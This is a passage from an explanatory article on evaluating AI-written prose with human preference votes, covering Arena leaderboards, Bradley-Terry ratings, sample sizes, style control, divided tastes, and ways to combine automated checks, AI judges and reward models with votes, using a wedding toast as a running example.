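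Surge's examples make the claim easier to believe, though a company can choose which examples to show. One prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. EQ-Bench's judge preferred a story that had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several expert judges unanimously preferred the other story. The railway toast might win in the same way, with a judge that rewards literary devices and doesn't penalize using too many.

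Experts and crowds are harder to compare, because they seldom judge the same texts. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether *n-gram novelty*, the rarity of a text's word combinations, is a good measure of creativity. The Creativity Index relies on this idea. Twenty-six professional writers judged whether individual phrases in human and AI prose made sense, fitted their context and seemed original. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The writers judged phrases in the quarter with the rarest wording, such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", not creative about 91% of the time.

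The writers seldom agreed on which phrases were original. At least three of them read each passage, but they made only about 600 judgements of "original" in total, spread across 589 of the 2,783 phrases. Experts who agree on which of two toasts is better may still disagree about which lines make it better.

Saakyan and colleagues then had GPT-5 count the original phrases and the ill-fitting ones in two sets of 450 paired passages. Three expert writers had voted on one set, and Arena's visitors on the other. Both groups tended to prefer passages with more original phrases, though this was less clear for Arena's visitors. The visitors also tended to vote against passages with more ill-fitting phrases, but the number of ill-fitting phrases didn't predict the experts' choices.

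Experts may still object to bad phrasing, because GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that professional writers considered ill-fitting and may have flagged what sounds odd to an ordinary reader. The comparison is also indirect, since the experts compared human imitations of famous authors with AI ones, while the crowd compared two AI texts. The differences between the groups are small relative to their margins of error. The study is a reason to suspect that experts and crowds want different things from prose, but the poetry experiment, in which both groups rated the same poems, is much better evidence.

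### The case against open voting

Surge AI argues that casual voters decide within seconds and reward confident prose and polished formatting over coherence and restraint. Scale AI's figures on length and formatting support part of this argument. Scale AI's voters are not typical of the public, with a median age of 31 and 88.6% holding a degree. About 60% had voted three times or fewer, which limits the influence of enthusiasts but means most voters had little practice.

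Another objection is that a vote count hides individual taste. Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, argues that most research on "preference learning" predicts mass popularity and dismisses disagreement as noise. If 60% of voters like sentimental toasts and 40% like dry ones, a model that always writes sentimental toasts will lead the ranking and disappoint the other 40%. Using slower or more expert voters doesn't solve this if the evaluator only adds up their votes.

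Gwern also objects that benchmarks score each answer in isolation, so they don't penalise a model for writing nearly the same thing every time. Bhat and colleagues had each model answer the same brief ten times and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the lower-ranked models for campaign ideas in the professionals' votes, but it was one of the two models whose answers varied most. A sibling who wants several toasts to choose from might prefer it to a model that wins more single comparisons.

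Voters' taste becomes a bigger problem when developers can tune models to it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, let a few companies test many private versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also found that Arena put some companies' models, notably Google's and OpenAI's, into far more comparisons than others and had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena, and they say this experience prompted the study.

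Weeks earlier, Llama 4's launch had caused a scandal because the version that scored high on Arena was not the one Meta released. Anyone who chose the public model for its ranking was relying on votes for a different model.

Arena accused the study's researchers of factual errors and misleading statements. It also said its policy already stopped developers from reporting their highest test score, because it published scores only for models that developers released. Willison found this argument unsatisfying. A developer that tests dozens of versions and releases the one with the highest score gains an advantage even if Arena publishes only that score.

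The advantage comes partly from luck and partly from a real difference in appeal. If all 27 versions would win half of their comparisons in the long run, the luckiest would still, on average, show a win rate of about 53% after 1,000 votes each. But if one version uses more bullet points and voters like bullet points, it will keep winning however many votes it receives, even if its answers are no better.

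Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), a score from private testing is preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. Chance results in the earlier votes don't affect the new ones. To address the Llama 4 problem, the policy also requires a developer that wants a score at launch for a model not yet available elsewhere to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ.

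Arena has other rules that address the complaints about unequal treatment. It now keeps a public list of retired models and has logged changes to its method since July 2025. Public models normally have an equal chance of selection, although new and leading ones can appear more often. Once a public model's test has started, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

The second part of the advantage remains, because developers may test several versions anonymously and withdraw any of them, and Arena gives those results only to the developer. Willison had asked for a footnote beside each leading model stating how many versions its developer tried and how they scored. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model came first because it is better in general or because its developer chose the version that best suited the voters.

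Developers can also learn voters' taste from the data. Arena gives developers conversations from private tests of their models, to help them improve those models, and periodically releases some of its data to the public. Scale AI promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, or any similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train models to suit its voters, but also harder for outsiders to check the ranking, whereas anyone can rerun Arena's published code on the votes it has released.

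## Turning preference votes into a ranking

Suppose people vote on wedding toasts by three models, A, B and C, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B in 60 votes, B beats C in 60, and A beats C in 66. Counting wins is enough to rank them because each pair received the same number of votes. On a site like Arena, one model may have been compared mostly with strong opponents and another mostly with weak ones, so a fair ranking has to account for the strength of each model's opponents.

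### From votes to ratings

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each model has a single strength, and that the log-odds of a win equal the difference in strengths. If A and B have strengths a and b, and P is the probability that A beats B,

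ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Models of equal strength each win half of the votes. Because log-odds add, odds multiply. A won 60 of 100 votes against B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B has the same odds against C. A should therefore beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69 times in 100. A won 66, so no set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed votes most probable.

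At those strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The results here are symmetrical, so B can have strength 0, A strength d and C strength −d. A won 126 of its 200 votes, which means

100 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 100 / (1 + e^(−2d)) = 126

Trial and error gives d ≈ 0.358. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 58.8% of the time, B beats C 58.8%, and A beats C 67.2%.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which comes from chess:

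rating = 1000 + 400 × strength / ln 10

This gives A 1062 points, B 1000 and C 938. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.57

A large difference in rank can reflect a small difference in preference. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena in May 2026. They put the leader's chance of beating the fiftieth model at 53%, but the rating formula gives 57% for a 50-point gap.

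People often call these scores Elo scores, but a true Elo system moves points from the loser to the winner after every vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that scores updated this way never settle, which is useful if the models or voters are changing. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes at once does settle on the models' true strengths, if those strengths are fixed.

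### How many votes a comparison needs

With n votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 / √n, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For 196 votes,

1.96 × 0.5 / √196 = 0.07

so a win rate of 57% is just distinguishable from a coin toss. A win rate of 52% needs a margin of 0.02, which takes about 2,400 votes.

An evaluator should plan for more than that. If the true rate is 52%, about half of all samples of 2,400 votes will show a lower rate and miss the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, 2.80 replaces 1.96 in the formula:

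n = (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,900

| True win rate | Rating lead | Votes if the observed rate matches | Votes for an 80% chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 96 | 196 | 263 |
| 57% | 49 | 196 | 400 | 537 |
| 55% | 35 | 384 | 784 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,401 | 4,900 | 6,575 |

The last column uses a rule from Lee (2026), *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which divides 2.63 by the square of the margin over 50% to get the number of votes needed. Lee recommends estimating that margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full comparison needs about 731 votes. The pilot is only a rough guide because, with 50 votes, the 56% figure has a margin of error of 14 points.

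Close contests are common. Lee found that 17.6% of pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes had a win rate within ten points of even. The figure was 14.2% for a set of image comparisons and 41% for a set of code comparisons. If a test of two closely matched models finds no winner, it may have had too few votes.

These counts leave out ties and assume that votes are independent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 44% of those between versions of the same model were ties. At that rate, getting 4,900 decisive votes would take about 8,750 votes in total. Repeated votes from a few people are also weaker evidence of what the public prefers than the same number of votes from different people.

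### Intervals and tied ranks

The bootstrap is one way to calculate a confidence interval for a rating. A program draws a new set of votes from the original ones, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site replaced this method in July 2025 with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals much faster.

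Applying a similar formula to the toast example gives each rating a margin of about 33 points.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1062 | 1029 to 1095 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1000 | 967 to 1033 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 938 | 905 to 971 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

The last column follows a method that Arena introduced in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Neighbouring models often have overlapping intervals, so the votes don't determine their order.

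Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a very cautious rule. Even A and C are tied because either could rank second, although A leads C by 124 points with a margin of error of 58. A's lead over B, 62 points with a margin of error of 57, is also just distinguishable from zero. An evaluator comparing two particular models should calculate the interval for the difference between them.

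Arena also gives more weight to votes on pairs of models that it has compared less often, so that popular pairings don't dominate the fit. This widens the intervals and produces more ties. In December 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released Arena-Rank, the Python package that calculates its leaderboards. An evaluator can use it on any set of pairwise votes, including votes on toasts.

When two leading models are nearly level, very few votes can decide which comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. The researchers searched for the votes with the most influence, so removing two at random would rarely change the leader. In a smaller set of 3,355 votes, 92 had to be removed to change the leader.

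Intervals also depend on the assumption that a single strength score is enough to describe each model. Using only the 100 direct votes between A and B, A's lead would be 70 points with a margin of 70. Adding the votes against C reduces the margin to 57, but that reduction depends on assuming that results against C are informative about how A and B compare.

Bakshi and colleagues found that this assumption is slightly wrong for related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the decisive votes between it and Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. This is probably because voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently.

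Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. But the correction matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure the new version's win rate against the old one to within three points. Votes against other models leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many the developer collects.

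### Style control

Since voters tend to favour longer and more richly formatted answers, *style control* estimates how much these features contribute and removes their effect from the ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add them to the Bradley-Terry equation. With length alone, it becomes

log-odds that A wins = a − b + s × (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

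Dividing by the total length makes a 20-token difference count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates the length effect, s, together with the models' strengths. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length, which shows whether the same model wins more often when it writes more.

Suppose A's toasts are always 200 words long, B's are always 100, and A wins 60% of the votes between them. The length term is then s/3. If we estimate s to be 0.9 from votes on many other pairs, length accounts for 0.3 of A's log-odds of 0.405. With the remaining 0.105, A would win about 53% of votes if the toasts were equally long, and its lead would fall from 70 points to 18.

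Li and colleagues also controlled for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They warn that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it contains a useful explanation, and the regression can't separate that benefit from the effect of padding.

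In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

Whether to remove such effects depends on the request. The sibling asked for a warm toast, so controlling for positive tone would take away credit for doing what the sibling wanted. Controlling for bold text is harmless for a speech. Length is less clear. If voters are choosing which toast to read out, a 200-word toast that wins by telling a better story deserves its votes, but it still breaks the 100-word limit. Enforcing the limit with a checker before the vote is better than adjusting for length afterwards.

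People judge creative work partly by its rhythm, tone and length. A rating that controls for style is useful for investigating why a model wins, but it doesn't predict which poem or speech readers will prefer. Li and colleagues accept that choosing what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation. An evaluator should therefore choose before seeing the ranking, and publish the ratings both with and without the control.

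Some effects on votes are unrelated to the quality of the answers, whatever the task. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two of them. In one type of comparison, the answer on the left had an advantage. Models also had an advantage when a model from the same company had written earlier parts of the conversation.

### Divided tastes

Take the earlier case of voters split 60 to 40 between sentimental and dry toasts. If those who like sentimental toasts choose A nine times in ten, and the rest choose B nine times in ten, A's overall win rate is

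0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

That is a lead of 56 points, the same as if every voter mildly preferred A and chose it 58% of the time.

We can tell the two cases apart by having the same people vote more than once, but not by collecting more votes of the same kind. If each person compares A and B on two similar requests, the divided voters will pick the same model both times in 82% of cases, compared with only 51% for voters who all lean slightly towards A.

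The problem can affect a whole leaderboard. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, construct two populations that choose among six models. In the divided population, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the mixed population, tastes vary more, but the votes between any two models split the same way as in the divided one. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models from a to f for both populations. Everyone's favourite is in the top three in the mixed population, but in the divided one the last-placed model, f, is the favourite of 40% of people.

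Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule against this. For a top three, for example, no more than a third of users should prefer any one excluded model to all three. In simulations based on Arena data, the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke the corresponding rule for the top four or five, while their method did not. The simulated users' tastes came from rankings for different types of prompt, so the simulations show the problem is plausible but not how many real users it affects.

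*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared the results with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo scores and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. Both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap between them. The users wrote an average of 59 distinct prompts each, while 20 models form 190 pairs, so much of the disagreement between individual and overall rankings is probably noise.

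### Separate ratings for separate groups

Leaderboards can show some of these differences by fitting a separate ranking to each category of request. Arena has one for writing, literature and language, which is more relevant to a toast than the overall ranking. Category rankings are less precise because they use fewer votes, and a category with a quarter of the votes has confidence intervals about twice as wide. They also still combine votes from people who like sentimental toasts with votes from people who like dry ones.

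Another approach adjusts for who is voting. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) gives each model a baseline strength, adjusts it for the voter's age, ethnicity and political group, then weights the groups to match the census. This corrects for an unrepresentative set of voters, but two people of the same age and politics may still disagree about whether to tease the groom.

Moondra and colleagues argue that language divides Arena's voters more than the type of task does. Rankings fitted to one language's votes predicted those votes much more confidently than the overall ranking did. Part of this difference is probably overfitting, because the researchers tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it, and a group needed only 50 votes to get a ranking of up to 52 models. But random groups of votes showed smaller differences between models, which suggests that language matters.

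They also report that a set of five rankings covers over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five predicts it with enough confidence. This test is easy to pass because a confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every vote. The result therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups.

### Preferences that go in a circle

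Sometimes no ranking fits the votes at all. Suppose three guests rank a funny toast, a plain one and one about railways:

| Guest | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funny | Plain | Railway |
| 2 | Plain | Railway | Funny |
| 3 | Railway | Funny | Plain |

The funny toast beats the plain one, the plain one beats the railway one, and the railway one beats the funny one, each by two votes to one. Each guest's preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. This is called the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such preferences, because a single score always puts the answers in order. Bradley-Terry would give all three toasts the same strength and predict an even vote for each pair, although the actual votes were two to one.

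Cycles seem to matter little on Arena. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found one among low-ranked models in early votes, but its rankings otherwise mostly matched the Elo ratings. When Bakshi and colleagues tried more flexible models, including one that allows cycles, prediction errors on new votes fell by at most about 0.02%. An evaluator comparing a few toasts can spot any cycle in the table of wins for each pair.

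### Whether any answer was good enough

Like a single vote, a rating only compares models with each other. Adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction, so the 1000 at the centre of the scale doesn't represent any level of quality. "Both bad" votes would give some evidence of quality, but Moondra and colleagues, for example, drop them all before fitting their rankings.

An evaluator can anchor the scale by including a toast that the sibling has already approved. Voters compare it blind with the models' toasts, and it gets a rating from the fit like any other competitor. If the approved toast has 1000 points and a model has 930, the model wins about 40% of votes against a toast known to be good enough. The sibling still has to check each draft, because a model that usually writes acceptable toasts may mention Mark in the next one.

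## Combining automated scores with human preferences

Suppose a user asks for a toast that doesn't mention Mark. A voter who has never heard of him may choose one that does. A program can detect his name every time, but it can't measure how moving a toast is. An evaluator can combine automated scores with votes in four ways: discard answers that break a hard requirement before people vote, take a weighted sum of the scores and votes, use a small sample of human votes to correct an AI judge, or train a reward model to predict the votes.

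### Discard first, then vote

A *gate* is a requirement that an answer must meet before it reaches the voters. Suppose a model writes 20 drafts of the toast. The evaluator removes two that hint at Mark and one that invents a childhood memory. The sibling then chooses among the other 17, so a draft that fails the gate can't win, however much the sibling would have liked it.

A requirement should be a veto only if nothing else in the toast could make up for breaking it. For the sibling, nothing could make up for a reference to Mark or an invented fact about the couple. A 104-word toast breaks the exact word limit but could still be the best draft. A cutoff at 150 words, roughly the most anyone can comfortably say in a minute, would remove the speeches that are plainly too long and let the voters judge the rest.

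The check also has to be accurate, because a gate turns every mistaken "fail" into a lost toast. If all nine scored requirements were gates, and each check independently rejected 3% of good toasts by mistake, about a quarter of the good toasts would never reach the voters:

0.97^9 ≈ 0.76

A person should therefore read whatever an unreliable check rejects, such as a toast that begins "Mark my words". Gates also let some bad toasts through. If 10% of drafts hint at Mark and the AI judge catches 70% of those, about 3% of the surviving drafts hint at him.

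When the aim is to compare models, the evaluator needs a rule for the discarded answers. Suppose 60% of model A's toasts and 95% of model B's pass the gates, and A wins 65% of the votes when both pass. A looks better if only those votes count. But if a toast that fails loses to one that passes, A wins just 40% of all contests:

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.05 ≈ 0.40

B wins 58%, and both toasts fail in the other 2%. The first figure is useful to someone who will generate many drafts and discard most of them, and the second is useful to someone who will use whatever draft they get.

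Gates can favour dull writing. A toast with three stories has more chances to break a rule than a toast with none, so the ones that pass may just be the safest drafts. The evaluator can check for this by including a few discarded toasts in the vote. If toasts just over a word limit win repeatedly, that suggests the limit is too strict. But a win for a toast that mentions Mark doesn't suggest that the rule against mentioning him is too strict, since the voters don't know who he is.

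Sometimes no draft passes. A vote would still have produced a winner, so the empty result is worth reporting.

### Adding scores with weights

A weighted score lets a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another:

score = w × constraint score + (1 − w) × quality score

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one toast breaks a requirement by naming Mark but meets the other eight, and readers give it 0.9 for quality. Another toast meets all nine requirements and gets 0.7. With w at 0.5, which weights both measures equally, the first toast scores 0.89 and the second 0.85, so the first ranks higher even though naming Mark makes it unusable. Weights therefore suit only qualities that the person asking would trade against each other, and the evaluator should first apply any gates (requirements that a response must meet).

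One way to choose a weight is to find the one that best matches people's votes. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for code, which a programmer may reject even when it works. For example, if someone asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers using a loop, a function that calls itself instead can return the right numbers but still break the instruction.

They began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a tool that checks the style of Python code, and added some instructions about documentation. After merging overlapping rules and removing easy ones, they had 30 instructions, each with its own checker. One instruction limits line length, and another limits the number of branches in each function. A model then picked five relevant, compatible instructions for each of 1,140 practical programming problems and 1,055 contest problems.

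The instructions slightly reduced the number of working programs. On the practical problems, the share solved fell by an average of 5.8% in relative terms when all five instructions were in the prompt. It fell by 9.3% when the models wrote a program and then revised it for one instruction at a time, although they followed more of the instructions that way. With all five in the prompt, the best model met every instruction on 46.75% of the practical problems and 40.95% of the contest problems. Rejecting every program that broke any of the five instructions would therefore have discarded more than half of the best model's programs, including many that worked.

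Zhong and colleagues then compared the scores of 31 models with their ratings on Arena's coding leaderboard, which draws on more than 800,000 votes. For each model, Func is the share of the original problems that it solved, and IF is the share of tasks on which it followed a single added instruction. They combined the two as

composite = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

and tried values of α from 0 to 1. On both sets of problems, a mixture tracked the ratings clearly better than either score alone. The best α on the practical problems was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line. By Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, it was 0.7. The contest problems gave similar weights. When Zhong and colleagues used just one score, IF predicted the ratings better on the practical problems and Func did so on the contest problems.

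Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.7 can change how models rank. The table applies both weights to two models' published results on the practical problems.

| Model | Func | IF | Composite, α = 0.4 | Composite, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.35 | 82.19 | 63.1 | 72.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.19 | 85.00 | 62.3 | 73.7 |

Thirty-one models is a small sample for fitting a weight. For example, a correlation of 0.7 across 31 models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.84. The models also come from only ten families, and models in the same family tend to be similar, so they provide less independent evidence than 31 unrelated models would. Because the search for the weight α includes 0 and 1, which each use one score alone, the best mixture can never do worse than either score on the data used to choose it. The margin that Zhong and colleagues found is still evidence for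 mixing, but they chose the weight and measured its success on the same models. A stricter test would leave out one family, choose α using the other nine, predict the left-out family's ratings, and repeat this for every family.

α also doesn't measure how important instruction-following is to voters, because its value depends on how widely each score varies. If harder instructions doubled the spread of IF, a smaller α would have the same effect on the ranking. Arena's voters never saw these 30 instructions. Models that follow them well may also explain their code more clearly, and voters may be rewarding that clarity. A safer conclusion is that test results miss something voters care about, and instruction-following scores capture part of it.

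An evaluator comparing three models that write toasts can't fit a weight, because three ratings are too few to tell one weight from another. It makes more sense to ask the sibling beforehand how much extra warmth would justify a slightly long speech.

### Adding what voters can't check

Fitting an automated score's weight to human votes can't correct for what voters overlook. Few voters look up the facts in an answer, so factual accuracy would probably get a small weight even if it mattered a great deal. In 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that includes accuracy and set its weight at 25% by judgement.

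To build it, Arena samples comparisons from its ordinary votes and extracts each claim that someone could check on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using claims that it has already verified. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of ratings to both kinds of result, using the Bradley-Terry model for each, by minimising

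0.75 × error in predicting votes + 0.25 × error in predicting factual results

along with a small penalty on extreme ratings. Arena scales the factual results so that they vary as much as the votes do. This makes its 25% easier to interpret than the α in *SWE-IF*, which depends on the spread of each score.

An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model could therefore do well on the factual part by refusing to answer, but it would lose votes. If neither answer contains a checkable claim, only the vote counts.

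Arena labelled over two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceX's Grok models generally held steady or gained, Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation, so the factual results add information that the votes lack.

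Averaging treats every claim as equally important. An answer with ten trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood averages about 0.91, which is higher than a short answer whose claims average 0.90. An evaluator who cares about the dangerous falsehood needs a separate check that fails any answer containing one, whatever its average.

The method would do little for the toast, because a web search can't confirm how the couple met. Arena skips claims of this sort, so a toast full of invented memories might contain nothing it would check. The only way to catch them is to ask the sibling or compare the toast with a list of facts the sibling has approved.

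### Correcting a cheap judge with a human sample

An AI judge can compare 10,000 pairs of toasts in the time people take to compare 400. The human sample is accurate on average but noisy, while the judge's much larger sample is steadier but may be biased (*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, 2024). *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two by measuring the judge's bias on the pairs people also judged and subtracting it from the judge's overall result.

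Suppose the judge prefers model A's toast in 62% of the 10,000 pairs. People vote on a random 400 of them. On those 400, the judge prefers A in 60% and people in 54%, so the judge overstates A's win rate by six points. The corrected estimate is

62 − (60 − 54) = 56%

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree about single pairs, and a small overall bias can hide a lot of disagreement. Say they disagree on 60 of the 400 pairs, or 15%. In 42 of those the judge chose A and the person chose B, and in 18 it was the other way round, which produces the six-point bias. The variance of the estimate is approximately

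(0.15 − 0.06²) / 400 + (0.62 × 0.38) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00039

The first term comes from measuring the bias on only 400 pairs, and the second from the judge's own sample. The square root gives a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human votes alone. But if the judge and people disagree on 30% of pairs, with the same six-point bias, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the human votes alone. In this example the correction stops helping once disagreement passes about 24%, and AI judges often disagree with people more than that about creative quality.

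Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic removed this danger in a 2024 version called PPI++, which gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the sample)

In the example, this is 54 + λ × (62 − 60). With λ at 1 it gives the earlier estimate of 56%, and with λ at 0 it gives the human result of 54%. The evaluator calculates the best weight from the 400 shared pairs:

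λ = covariance of people's and the judge's choices / (variance of the judge's choices × (1 + 400 / 10,000))

The covariance is high when people and the judge tend to choose the same toast, and close to zero when their choices are unrelated.

| | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, human votes alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard error, full correction | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Best λ | 0.69 | 0.38 |
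| Standard error, weighted | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Weighted estimate | 55.4% | 54.8% |

With 15% disagreement, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 760 human votes, nearly double the 400 used. With 30% disagreement, it is only as precise as one from about 470. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so it adds only a little noise from estimating λ.

The judge's bias may also differ between kinds of toast. It might favour A strongly on sentimental toasts and hardly at all on dry ones. The stratified method divides the pairs into such groups, corrects each group separately, and averages the results, weighted by group size. In the original paper's experiments, this gave considerably narrower confidence intervals than either human labels alone or the ordinary correction.

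In practice, the savings in human labels can be modest. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that, on one set of tasks, earlier correction methods narrowed the confidence interval to 93% of its width with human labels alone, and the paper's new method narrowed it to 85%. The paper equates the 85% figure with needing 60% fewer human labels, but it corresponds to about 28% fewer, because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

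These calculations all assume that people judge a random sample of the same pairs. If the volunteers skip long toasts, the correction measures the judge's bias on short ones and applies it to all toasts. The correction also fixes only the average, and the judge is still wrong about the same individual toasts, so the sibling can't rely on it to choose between two drafts. And a bias measured for A against B may be quite different for A against C.

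### Predicting the votes

A reward model can estimate a new model's rating before anyone has voted on its answers. Arena's system for this, AutoEval, produces a ranking in under an hour. Its reward model, trained on millions of Arena votes, takes a request and one answer and outputs a score for that answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request into a predicted chance of winning. If A's toast scores 1.2 and B's scores 0.8, A gets 0.6 of a vote and B gets 0.4.

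To rate a new model, Arena takes real requests from its site, each with another model's answer. The new model answers the same requests, and the reward model compares its answers with the existing ones. Arena adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the rating as usual. It labels the result an AutoEval score, then updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena tested the method with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate all the models that joined later. The predicted ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most of the predicted scores were well within the live scores' confidence intervals. A high correlation is easier to reach when some models are much better than others, so the results for close pairs are more informative. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time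 when the true gap was more than ten points, and every time when it was more than 15. This accuracy is impressive because a model with a ten-point lead wins only about 51.4% of votes.

Testing on later models is also the right design, because a reward model can look very good on models like those it learned from. But models released a few months later may not be very different. Suppose that longer toasts usually won in the training votes because they had better stories. The reward model might learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Its predictions would stay accurate until a new model wrote long toasts without stories, which it would overrate. Developers could produce such a model by accident if they trained it on Arena's released votes, since it would learn to score well with a similar reward model.

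Arena acknowledges that voters' expectations change and that the differences between strong models are becoming subtler, so it has to keep adding recent votes to the training data. An evaluator can also use the first few hundred live votes on a new model to correct the reward model's predictions, as with an AI judge. If those votes differ from the predictions by much more than chance would explain, the new model probably does something the old ones didn't.

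Arena says the model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading AI judges such as GPT-5. That is a good reason to use it to shortlist models, but not to choose the speech, because even a perfect prediction of Arena's votes would reflect the taste of most voters there, which may not be the sibling's.

### When the scores disagree

Combining scores can hide where they disagree, which is the most useful information in them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmark results into one number, had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first. Artificial Analysis's index put Astra only three points behind (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had six models do tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand, none of them, including Fable and Astra, met the standard Epoch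 AI sets for its employees.

The grading used rubrics, so this was not a preference vote, but it does compare automated benchmark scores with the judgement of people who know what they need from the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of the same project. A score was the share of rubric items that the work met, and 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The six models in that round attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each model had one attempt, with about the same background information as a new employee.

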